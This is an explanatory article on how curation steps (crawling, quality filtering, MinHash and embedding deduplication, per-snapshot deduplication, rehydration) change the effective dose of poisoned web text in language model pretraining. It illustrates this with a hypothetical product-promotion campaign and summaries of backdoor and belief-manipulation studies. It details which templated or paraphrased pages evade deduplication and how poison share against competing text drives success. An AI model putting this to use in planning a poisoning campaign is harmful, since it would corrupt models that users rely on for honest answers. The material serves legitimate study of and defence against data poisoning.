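# How deduplication, quality filtering and source weighting change the dose of poisoned text in language model training

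## What is an effective poison dose, and why does it differ from the number of pages published?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a corpus of billions or trillions of words. Most of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in the corpus to make the finished model behave as the poisoner wants. A poisoner usually has no direct access to the corpus and can only publish text that might end up in it. Developers run web text through a series of cleaning steps, called the curation pipeline, mainly to remove junk and repetition. The effective poison dose is the amount of poisoned text that the model trains on after those steps, counting repetitions.

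Suppose a company wants chatbots to recommend its kitchen scale and publishes 10,000 web pages praising it. This is an attempt at untriggered poisoning, because the company wants to change the model's ordinary answers to anyone who asks about kitchen scales. Much of the research on poisoning is instead about backdoors, which are behaviours planted in training that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might write normally until a message contains a particular odd string, then produce gibberish.

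### The route from a web page to a training run

The first step is crawling, in which a program called a crawler follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive that releases a new crawl, called a snapshot, about once a month. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the Olmo models, and for all of two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. Some of the company's pages are never saved, because the crawler misses them or the host site blocks it. Others appear in several snapshots and may enter the corpus more than once.

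The developer then extracts the text, using software that strips out each page's code, menus and boilerplate and keeps what looks like the main content. A language detector then checks each document. The one in Dolma 3 keeps a document if it estimates a probability above 0.65 that the text is English. Rule-based filters remove documents that come from blocked addresses, have an unusual length, or contain too many symbols or too much internal repetition. A quality classifier, which is a small model, then scores each page by its similarity to text its builders chose as good, and the developer removes pages that score below a threshold.

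Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact copies are easy to find. Near-duplicates share most of their wording, as 500 pages would if the company filled in one template with 500 city names. To find them among billions of documents, developers commonly use MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap by comparing short signatures computed from each. Deduplication groups pages it treats as copies of one another into a duplicate cluster and, in the simplest case, keeps one page from each cluster.

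The developer then mixes the remaining text, choosing how much to take from each source. The developer may upweight a trusted source, which means giving it more than its natural share of the mix. During training the model reads the text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An epoch is one full pass over the corpus, so a page counts twice if training runs for two epochs.

Pipelines run their steps in different orders, and the order can change the dose. In the Dolma 3 filters, as Graf and colleagues reproduced them, the rules come before the language detector, and deduplication is an additional step. If deduplication comes first, the quality classifier scores only one of a template's 500 pages. If the classifier comes first, it scores all 500, and the template stays in the corpus if at least one passes. If each page independently had a 1% chance of passing, at least one would pass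 99% of the time. Pages from one template would in practice get similar scores, so the real figure should be much lower, though it cannot be lower than the chance for a single page.

The survival rate is the share of documents that remain after data processing, and it can be very small. For text planted in public comment sections, Graf and colleagues estimate an end-to-end inclusion rate of 0.13% of crawled pages. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) makes the same adjustment for poisoned chemical data. It reports an "effective poisoning rate", the fraction of attempted poisoned records that pass a chemistry filter and can reach the learner. For web text, the survival rate alone does not determine the dose, because documents also differ in length and in how often training repeats them.

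### The dose as a sum

The dose can be written as a sum over duplicate clusters, with *k* standing for each cluster in turn:

D = Σₖ (cₖ × pₖ × rₖ × tₖ)

Here *c* is the number of copies left after deduplication, *p* is the probability that a copy passes the other stages, *r* is the number of times the model trains on each copy that passes, and *t* is the number of tokens in each copy. The result is the expected number of poisoned tokens.

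Competing evidence is training text on the same entity or claim that does not support the poisoner's message: independent reviews of the scale, a consumer magazine's comparison, an encyclopedia article on its maker. The same sum over those documents gives a second quantity, E. The poisoner's share of everything the model reads on the subject is then

share = D / (D + E)

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. The company's 10,000 pages use 20 templates, with 500 pages per template. Deduplication reduces them to 20 documents, of which 10 pass the filters. The competing text consists of 40 independent pages left after curation and one encyclopedia article that appears three times in training. Each document is 500 tokens long.

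| Text about the scale | Clusters | Copies left in each | Chance of passing | Times shown | Tokens per copy | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's pages | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Independent pages | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 20,000 |
| Encyclopedia article | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 500 | 1,500 |

The company published 5 million tokens, and the model trains on 5,000 of them. The company's share is 5,000 out of 26,500 tokens, or about 19%. If all 10,000 pages had reached training once each, the share would have been 99.6%.

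This figure is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If deduplication misses enough near-duplicates to leave five copies of each template, the share rises to 54%. If the scale is so obscure that only two independent pages mention it and no encyclopedia does, ten surviving documents make up 83% of the text on the subject. The company's success depends as much on the amount other people have written about the scale as on the amount the company publishes.

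The formula treats one article shown three times as equal to three separate articles, though models may not learn that way. It also gives only an average. If the 20 templates share an advertising style, they may well all pass or all fail the quality classifier, in which case an expected ten documents would mean 20 in some pipelines and none in others.

### Counting documents and counting tokens

Researchers state the size of a dose in two ways, as a number of documents or as a share of all training tokens. The choice affects how worrying a result looks. A fixed share means that the poisoner's work grows with the corpus. A fixed count means that it stays the same while corpora grow. (The share of all training tokens is also much smaller than the share in the formula above, which counts only text on one subject. The company's 5,000 tokens would be about two parts in 100 million of a 260-billion-token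 corpus.)

The earlier of the two main results used a share. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. The experiments had four goals:

- *Denial of service*: the model produces gibberish when it meets a trigger.
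- *Context extraction*: a trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which may be private.
- *Jailbreaking*: a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.
- *Belief manipulation*: the model favours one product over a competitor, or gets a chosen factual comparison wrong, with no trigger at all.

Zhang and colleagues then put the models through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They used supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answer marked as better in each pair. Three of the four attacks still had measurable effects afterwards, but ordinary safety training overwrote the fourth, jailbreaking.

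Zhang and colleagues tested belief manipulation on 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. They measured whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the poisoner's choice than to the opposite answer, on questions held out of training. The poisoned models leaned towards the poisoner's choice for both products and facts. But the dose was large. Poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, or 100 million tokens, which would be about a million per pair if spread evenly. They tried lower rates only for denial of service, where the effect survived post-training at 0.001%, so their work does not show how small a dose could shift a preference. It also cannot show whether a poison's effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the training data, because every model trained on the same number of tokens.

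Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) designed the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* to make that separation. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard estimate of the best balance between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every setting three times, for 72 models in all.

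The poisoned documents were again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of that for the largest. The effect stayed about the same even though the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training set would have required about 155,000 documents of that length.

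Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to plant a backdoor that switched it from English to German. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. In fine-tuning, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. However, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that poison at 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus outlasted post-training, most strongly in their largest model, and that some effect remained at far lower rates.

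All of these studies put the poison directly into the training set, so their figures are doses. Someone poisoning the data through the open web would have to publish more than the dose, and how many times more depends on the survival rate.

### Why a constant count may not carry over to opinions

A good trigger is a string that almost nobody else uses, so the clean corpus contains no text about what should follow it. In the share formula, E is then zero and the poisoner's share is 100% however large the corpus grows. The extra clean text in the experiments by Souly and colleagues was about other things and never contradicted the poison. The formula therefore suggests it would be a mistake to assume that 250 documents are enough to change a model's output on any subject.

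A product or a politician has competing evidence, and a larger crawl will usually bring in more of it. Suppose the corpus in the kitchen scale example grows tenfold and the competing text grows with it, while the company still has ten documents. Its share falls from 19% to a little over 2%, and restoring the old share would take 100 documents. In general, to hold a share *s*, the poisoner needs a dose of

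D = E × s / (1 − s)

which rises in proportion to the competing evidence. Whether a model's opinions really track the share in this way is an empirical matter, but a constant count is not the natural expectation.

The argument is weaker for an invented brand name, a new product or a person nobody has written about. E is then close to zero even without a trigger, so the case begins to resemble a backdoor, and a few hundred poisoned documents might be enough. Text about an entity protects it, and the overall size of the corpus is a poor guide to how much of that text there is.

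*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) counts poison in the same way. In its theoretical model, each training sample bears on one of many items and has a small fixed probability of being poisoned. When there are few samples relative to items, most items get no poison and a small proportion get a single poisoned sample. When samples are plentiful, each item gets many clean and poisoned samples, and chance variation averages out. The same overall poisoning rate can therefore expose individual facts to very different amounts of poison, depending on how many samples there are per item.

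Clean text in general is not competing evidence, and it does not reliably dilute the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which adding clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones can strengthen the poison's effect, depending on the kind of clean data. When the poisoned examples carried a trigger, general instruction data removed the bad behaviour on prompts without the trigger but not on prompts with it. Fine-tuning results are weak evidence about pretraining, but these count against assuming that more ordinary text makes a model safer.

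*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides some evidence on how a model turns a share of the text into a share of its answers. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% across model sizes, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the lengths of the solutions. One false rule of a different construction received less than its share, so consistency does not guarantee that a false claim keeps its share. A promotional campaign repeats one consistent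 message, and these results give little reason to expect training to discount it below its share, although arithmetic in very small models is very different from consumer advice.

### Measured doses against competing text

Researchers could settle the matter by pretraining a set of models with a fixed amount of untriggered poison, adding genuine text about the same entity in steps, and measuring how fast the effect fades. Several recent studies cover parts of this experiment.

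Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, come closest. They took existing models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on statements of 52 facts, some true and some replaced by a plausible falsehood. With 10% of the statements false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it passed 55%. The rate rises with the poisoner's share, as expected from the formula, but at an even split it is well below one half. Part of the gap arises because a quarter to a third of answers were typically ambiguous. Another likely reason is that the models had already learned the true facts in their original pretraining, and the 50% figure does not count that competing evidence. Because the new corpus consisted only of such statements, more false text also meant less true text, so the experiment cannot separate the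 effect of a larger dose from the effect of less competing text.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also trained existing models further, but counted the dose as false statements per fact. At 500 false statements about a country's capital, two small models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each. At 1,000, eight models favoured the false one in 95.8–100% of cases when asked directly. Decisions that depended on the fact shifted much less, by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A second experiment used real posts that overstated arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. After training on 100 such passages, which took up 1.76% of the token budget, the models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The researchers tested false statements both in place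 of true ones and alongside them, but leave varying the amount of true text kept to future work.

Graf and colleagues pretrained models from scratch with untriggered brand preferences at three token rates, and left the competing text in the corpus unchanged. None of these studies varies the competing text while holding the poison fixed. They therefore don't show how many documents it would take to shift a model's opinion of a well-known product, and the figure of 250 can't be used as an estimate.

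Even with a full dose curve, we could not fully predict which products a model recommends from what it has read about them. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) studied 102 models across 42 product categories and found that in 26 categories, the brand a model names when asked for one differs from the brand it recommends. The named brands are market leaders, while the recommended ones are mostly niche or specialist. In three open training pipelines, preference optimisation moved the recommendation by 11 to 24 points, although the preference data contained almost no brands.

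## What does near-duplicate removal do to thousands of copies of one promotional text?

In the kitchen scale example, deduplication kept one of the 500 pages made from each template. The number of pages kept per template is the term *c* in the dose formula. Reducing it from 500 to one accounts for most of the fall from 5 million published tokens to 5,000. Whether *c* is really one depends on how the company produced its pages and on what the developer's software treats as a copy.

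Developers use four kinds of deduplication, often several in a row. They differ in how they handle the text a promotional campaign might produce:

| Method | What it compares | One press release on many sites | Template with the city swapped | Paragraph shared by different pages | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashing | Whole documents | Removes copies whose extracted text is identical | Misses | Misses | Misses |
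| MinHash | Short sequences of words or characters | Removes most copies | Removes most copies if little else changes | Usually misses | Misses |
| Passage removal | Long repeated passages | Cuts the repeated text | Cuts long unchanged passages | Cuts the paragraph | Misses |
| Embeddings | Overall meaning | Removes most copies | Removes many copies | Depends on the rest of the page | May remove some |

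### Identical documents

A hash function turns a document into a short code, and identical documents get the same code. The developer computes a code for every document and keeps one document per code. This method, called exact hashing, takes little compute and removes many documents. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, applied it to 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of Common Crawl and had 41.4 billion left. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, for Dolma 3, rule-based filters first removed most of the crawl, and exact hashing then marked 67% of the remaining web documents as duplicates.

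Many of these duplicates are repeat crawls of the same page, not copies on different sites. In the earlier corpus described in *Dolma* (2024), keeping one document per web address removed 53.2% of documents. Removing identical texts then took out only 14.9% of the remainder, a figure that includes empty documents.

Exact hashing would reduce a press release that appears word for word on 300 sites to one document if the extracted text were the same each time. Often it isn't, because sites add their own headline, date or byline, and changing a single character changes the hash. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two copies of a news story that differed only in their opening, where one had a place name and the other had the initials of a news agency, so exact hashing would keep both.

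### Near-duplicates and MinHash

MinHash measures how much two documents overlap by breaking each into n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words or characters. The Jaccard similarity, *s*, is the number of distinct n-grams the two documents share, divided by the number of distinct n-grams that occur in either.

Take two very short promotional pages:

- Home cooks in Leeds trust this scale because it is accurate and easy to clean and fits in any drawer.
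- Home cooks in Bristol trust this scale because it is accurate and easy to clean and fits in any drawer.

Each has 20 words and therefore 16 five-word sequences. The city's name falls in four of them. The pages share the other 12, so

s = 12 / (12 + 4 + 4) = 0.6

Changing one word in 20 lowers the similarity this much because a single word can belong to five sequences. The drop is smaller on longer pages. If two 500-word pages differ only in the city name, and each names the city ten times with the mentions well apart, *s* is 0.82. With five-character sequences instead of five-word ones, the two short pages have a similarity of about 0.8. A paraphrase that shares no five consecutive words with the original has a word-level similarity of zero.

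A billion documents make about 500 million billion pairs, too many to compare directly. MinHash avoids this in three steps:

1. A hash function assigns a pseudo-random number to every n-gram in a document, and the software keeps only the smallest. It repeats this with many hash functions, and the list of smallest numbers is the document's signature. The software behind *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) uses five-word sequences and 112 hash functions.
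2. The software cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers. FineWeb has 14 bands of eight. (This *r* has nothing to do with the *r* in the dose formula.)
3. Two documents match if all the numbers in at least one band are the same. The software finds matches by grouping documents with identical bands, so it never has to go through all the pairs.

For any one hash function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly *s*. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to belong to any of their n-grams, and the two minima agree only when it belongs to a shared one. All *r* numbers in a band therefore agree with probability sʳ, and the chance that no band agrees is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. This gives

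P(match) = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Lee and colleagues used a much longer signature, with 450 bands of 20. The formula gives these chances of a match for the two settings:

| Similarity *s* | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With FineWeb's setting, the two short pages would match 21% of the time and the two 500-word pages about 95% of the time. A longer signature makes the cut-off sharper but takes more computation. Short bands make matching much looser. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web text, uses 16 bands of four, so more than 60% of pairs at *s* = 0.5 count as possible duplicates.

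Much of what MinHash finds is text built from templates. Lee and colleagues observed that many near-duplicates in C4, an older corpus drawn from Common Crawl, were computer-generated pages that differed only in dates or in the names of places, businesses or products. Their examples include pages selling parking near different restaurants and flights between different cities. The websites with the highest proportions of near-duplicates tended to be shops with many similar products. *MFAQ* (2021), which describes a collection of frequently asked questions, gives the example of hotel pages that repeat the same answer about airport shuttles and change only the hotel's name.

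### How linked pairs become clusters

MinHash produces pairs of matching documents, which the developer must then group into clusters. The usual method puts documents in the same cluster if a chain of matches connects them. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), if document A matches B and B matches C, all three form one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. The pipeline then keeps only one of the three.

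Chaining can make deduplication remove far more pages than the formula for a single pair suggests. Suppose a company publishes 1,000 variants of a page and every pair has a similarity of 0.5. Each pair has about a 5% chance of matching, but each page can match any of 999 others, so it links to about 53 of them on average. If the matches were independent, nearly all 1,000 pages would fall into one cluster, and only one page from that cluster would survive. At a similarity of 0.3, each page would have about one link, and the pages would form about 540 clusters.

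Real templates violate the assumption of independence, which can change the result substantially. Suppose every page consists of the same skeleton plus wording that occurs on no other page. Two pages can then match in a band only if all eight of the smallest numbers on both pages come from the skeleton. At *s* = 0.5, the skeleton supplies two-thirds of each page's n-grams, so a page has a (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, chance of meeting this condition in a given band and a 43% chance of meeting it in at least one of the 14 bands. The other 57% of pages match nothing, however many variants the company publishes. The average is still 53 links per page because the pages that do match tend to form large groups.

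The two assumptions give very different numbers of survivors from 1,000 pages with FineWeb's setting:

| Similarity of every pair | Average links per page | Survivors if matches are independent | Survivors with one skeleton and unique filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | about 540 | at least 970 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 1 | at least 570 |
| 0.7 | 564 | 1 | about 37 |
| 0.8 | 923 | 1 | about 2 |

A real campaign may not match either column, because several pages may use the same filler and some pairs will be much closer than others, which adds links that the skeleton model leaves out. But the last column shows why it isn't safe to assume one survivor per template. If the kitchen scale company's pages had a similarity of 0.7 within each template, about 19 of every 500 would survive under the skeleton model. With everything else in the example unchanged, the company's share of the text about its scale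 would rise from 19% to 82%.

Some pipelines check each candidate pair before linking it, which changes the outcome again. Lee and colleagues required each pair to have an actual Jaccard similarity above 0.8, and then an edit similarity above 0.8, which is based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one text into the other. *SomaliWeb v1* also describes an exact Jaccard check before clustering. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used the same 14 bands of eight as FineWeb, with character sequences, but linked a pair only if the similarity estimated from the full signatures was at least 0.8. *Olmo 3* describes exhaustive pairwise checks inside each cluster of web pages but no such check for academic PDFs. FineWeb and RefinedWeb count agreement in a single band as a match.

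An exact check at 0.8 would break every link between pages with a similarity of 0.7, and all 500 pages from each template would stay. Developers have good reason to check, since chaining can delete genuine pages that only resemble one another, but the check also spares promotional variants that are only moderately similar. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) describes a compromise for hospital records, in which clusters can grow through links but every pair within a cluster must stay above a minimum similarity. This prevents long chains from joining documents that have little in common.

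### Repeated passages

A paragraph of praise can recur on hundreds of pages that are otherwise different. Two such pages may have a low Jaccard similarity overall, so MinHash keeps both. Passage removal looks for the repeated text and deletes it from inside the documents.

A suffix array is one way to find repeated passages. The software joins all the documents into one string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. Identical passages then sit next to each other in the sorted list, so a single scan finds them all. Lee and colleagues removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. They had inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no false positives, and doubled the length for safety. By this measure, 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a news corpus, belonged to a passage that appeared elsewhere.

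In the Dolma 3 pipeline, this step comes after exact hashing and MinHash. *Olmo 3* describes a search for passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, that occur several times. The software keeps at least one occurrence of each and also deletes short stretches of text between two long repeated passages. The step removed 14% of the remaining text by size. It could shrink template pages that survived MinHash if their unchanged passages were long enough, and it could remove a swapped city name along with the wording on either side.

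A paragraph filter does a similar job by checking each paragraph against a record of earlier ones. Developers usually store the record in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that occasionally flags new text as a repeat but never misses a real one. *Dolma* reports that removing exact repeats cut 18.7% of paragraphs, again including empty ones. *LSHBloom* (2024) describes a looser version that breaks each paragraph into n-grams and deletes the paragraph if too many of them have occurred before. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) adds a second threshold, deleting the whole document when enough of its paragraphs are duplicates.

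In the dose formula, these methods mainly reduce *t*, the number of tokens in each surviving copy. A page whose only promotional content is a shared paragraph may stay in the corpus and contribute nothing to the dose. But the deletion can also remove useful context. Lee and colleagues warn that attribution text often recurs across documents, so it may be deleted and a model may learn the content without its source. A standard sponsorship notice could disappear in the same way, leaving an advertisement that reads like an independent review.

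### Similar meaning

If someone asks a language model to rewrite one advertisement 1,000 times, the resulting pages may share almost no five-word sequences. To find such pages, a developer can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The best-known method, SemDeDup, embeds every item, groups broadly similar items into clusters, compares pairs only within each cluster, and keeps one item from each set of close matches. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes applying this approach to video with 10,000 clusters, which removed about 30% of the training data.

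Li and colleagues added a step of this kind after MinHash, and it removed a further 19.4% of their documents. When they checked what MinHash had missed, they found mainly copies of the same page crawled at different times with small updates, and templates in which the changing values make up much of the page, such as tax rates for different places or salary calculators for different states. Some of these template clusters contained hundreds of thousands of documents. Their result is good evidence that embeddings catch templates that MinHash misses, but it is little evidence about whether they catch deliberate paraphrases, which were not among the two main types.

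Duplicates are hard to identify by similarity because texts about the same thing are often not copies. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label pairs at different levels of similarity and found that 37.5% of pairs scoring at least 0.99 out of 1 were not true duplicates. The share was 54.5% for pairs scoring between 0.95 and 0.96, and 85% for those between 0.90 and 0.92. They point out that specialist documents share so much terminology that a fixed threshold deletes many of them by mistake.

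Product reviews probably have the same problem. Forty independent reviews of one kitchen scale discuss the same features in similar terms, and they are the evidence that competes with the company's pages. If a strict threshold deleted half of these reviews and kept the company's ten surviving pages, the company's share would rise from 19% to 30%.

Li and colleagues reduced the errors with a voting rule. Each close match adds points to a document's score, from two for a similarity of 0.90 to eight for 0.99 or more, and the rule removes a document only if its total exceeds ten. This lowered the error rate, but only to 28% in the highest similarity band and 44% in the lowest. A document with a single close match always stays, while one of 1,000 rewrites could collect points from many of the others. The rule should therefore be more likely to remove mass-produced text than two reviews that happen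 to agree.

### Which copy stays

The developer's choice of which copy to keep from a cluster hardly matters when the copies differ only in the name of a city, but it matters a great deal when they differ in a claim. Suppose a magazine reports that the scale becomes inaccurate after a year, and nine other sites republish the article with that sentence reversed. All ten pages are near-duplicates and fall into one cluster, so the developer will keep either a poisoned copy or the magazine's original, which is competing evidence.

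Pipelines choose in different ways:

- *At random.* RefinedWeb does this, and Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, describe it as the default in DataTrove, a widely used open-source library. In the example an altered copy would survive nine times out of ten. If 200 newspapers had syndicated the original, the odds would strongly favour the original.
- *The first one processed.* Alrashed and Orabona do this so that repeated runs give the same result. The order of processing has no necessary connection with which page came first on the web.
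- *The longest.* This is the rule in *SomaliWeb v1*. It favours whichever version has text added to it.
- *The most recent.* This is the rule for web pages in *Olmo 3*. It keeps an honest publisher's corrections, but it also prefers an altered copy to an older original.
- *The best by some measure of quality.* For video, the Cosmos pipeline keeps the copy with the highest resolution. A text pipeline could use a quality classifier's score, although two pages that differ in one sentence would usually score almost the same.

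None of these rules depends on which claim is true. Random choice preserves the balance of claims on average across many clusters, but for a single article, a claim is either kept or lost entirely. Vinagre and colleagues modified DataTrove so that developers can keep every copy and label it with its cluster and the cluster's size. Developers can then use a different rule to choose which copy to keep, or use the cluster's size to decide how often to repeat the copy they keep, which is called rehydration.

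### Duplicate rates in real corpora

Lee and colleagues found that 3.04% of documents in C4 and 13.63% in RealNews were near-duplicates. Those rates are low partly because the builders of both corpora had already removed many duplicates by simpler means. Later figures are much higher. Alrashed and Orabona cite SlimPajama, a 2023 project that removed 49% of the open corpus RedPajama. When they combined existing web corpora in three languages, 41% to 45% of the tokens were redundant. Vinagre and colleagues used MinHash to cut 731 million documents from the Portuguese national web archive, whose crawlers visit some news sites every day, to 148 million.

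| Corpus | Method | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (Lee and colleagues) | MinHash with checks | 3% of documents |
| RealNews (Lee and colleagues) | MinHash with checks | 14% of documents |
| Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web text (Alrashed and Orabona) | MinHash with checks | 41–45% of tokens |
| Dolma 3 web pages (*Olmo 3*) | Exact hashing, then MinHash with checks | 67%, then 23% of the rest |
| Dolma 3 academic PDFs (*Olmo 3*) | MinHash | 2.3% of documents |
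| CuraWeb (Li and colleagues) | Exact hashing; later MinHash, then embeddings | 78%; later 66%, then 19% of the rest |
| Portuguese web archive (Vinagre and colleagues) | MinHash | 80% of documents |

These rates depend on the method as well as the text. MinHash removed 66% of documents in CuraWeb and 23% in Dolma 3, though both draw on many years of Common Crawl and had already gone through exact hashing. Part of the gap may arise because Dolma 3's builders split the documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each separately, which misses copies in different parts. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that running MinHash over the whole of a corpus already deduplicated in 16 parts would have removed another 45% of the documents. Corpora cleaned with a Bloom filter also still contained many near-duplicates by MinHash's standard.

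A high overall duplication rate is also weak evidence about promotional campaigns, because much of the duplication comes from crawling the same pages repeatedly. Cluster sizes are more informative. Lee and colleagues found that most near-duplicate clusters in C4, about 1.8 million, were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 documents each and the largest had 250,933. Keeping one copy from each cluster halves the dose from a pair and cuts the dose from the largest cluster by a factor of about 250,000.

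## When do copies survive deduplication or get counted again?

So far, the kitchen scale example has assumed that the developer deduplicates the whole corpus at once and trains on each surviving page once. Many developers instead deduplicate the corpus in separate parts, so a copy of the same page can survive in each part, or deliberately repeat pages that had many copies. They usually do so because the resulting models score better on standard tests. Deduplication may also fail to recognise reworded copies.

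### Copies in different parts of the corpus

Common Crawl revisits the same sites, so an archive of many snapshots holds many copies of any page that stays online. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus that keeps only the most recent copy from each group of near-duplicates. Fewer than 40% of the pages crawled before February 2023 survived, and fewer than 20% of those crawled around 2020.

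FineWeb's builders first tried to remove such copies from their whole English corpus, which consisted of 96 snapshots and held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They worked from the newest snapshot back to the oldest, removing pages that matched ones they already had. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on samples of 350 billion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that these models scored little better than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated, and far below models trained on RefinedWeb.

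To find out why, the builders compared the pages that global deduplication had kept from one late-2013 snapshot with those it had removed. The kept pages came to about 31 billion tokens and the removed pages to about 460 billion, or 171 billion once the builders had deduplicated the removed pages among themselves. A model trained on the removed pages did better than one trained on the kept pages. When the builders read the text, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting in the kept pages.

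A likely explanation is that useful pages stay online, so the crawler finds them again in later years and global deduplication deletes the 2013 copy. A page that soon went offline has no later copy, so deduplication keeps the 2013 one. This raises the share of short-lived pages, many of them junk, in the old snapshots.

The builders then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them matched RefinedWeb. The builders suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing duplicates from clusters smaller than about 100, roughly the number of crawls, can do harm. They also tried four lighter ways of removing repeats across snapshots, and all four lowered the scores. One kept a single document per web address and removed 71.5% of the tokens, so most of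 the text in the 20 trillion tokens came from addresses the crawler had visited more than once.

These experiments are good evidence about general ability, but the builders did not test for poisoning, and their test runs involved much less repetition than a full training run would. They gave the extreme example of 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. A sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each document 1.75 times on average, while one pass over all 20 trillion tokens would contain it 100 times.

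Under this policy, *c* in the dose formula is roughly the number of snapshots a page appears in. Competing pages multiply in the same way. If all the web pages about the kitchen scale stay online for 12 snapshots, the company's ten surviving documents become 120 and the 40 independent pages become 480. If the encyclopedia article still appears three times, the company's share rises only from 19% to 20%, although the model trains on 12 times as much poison. This increase matters more for a name with little or no competing text.

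The company's share falls to 4% if its pages went online just before the last two snapshots while the independent pages appear in all 12. Deduplicating each snapshot separately therefore gives an established product some protection against a recent campaign, but none against promotional pages that have been online as long as the independent ones.

Developers also split a corpus into shards, which are parts small enough to process separately. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, describe DCLM as limiting each document to roughly one copy per shard. If *m* copies fall at random into *n* shards and each shard keeps one, the expected number of survivors is

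n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ)

When a corpus is split into 16 shards and each is deduplicated separately, two copies leave 1.9 survivors on average, ten leave 7.6, and 500 leave 16. This method therefore removes almost nothing from small clusters and limits large ones to one copy per shard. It reduces 500 pages that share a template about 31-fold, compared with 500-fold for deduplication across the whole corpus.

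Copies can also survive when developers deduplicate each source separately. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) notes that developers most often do this because it is simpler and needs fewer resources, but that it leaves any overlap between sources in place. A press release that appears in both a web crawl and a separate news collection would then count twice.

### Pages that training repeats because they had copies

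In the methods above, the number of times a page appears in training is a side effect of how the developer divided the corpus. With rehydration, the developer deduplicates the whole corpus and then chooses how many times to include each page based on the size of its duplicate cluster.

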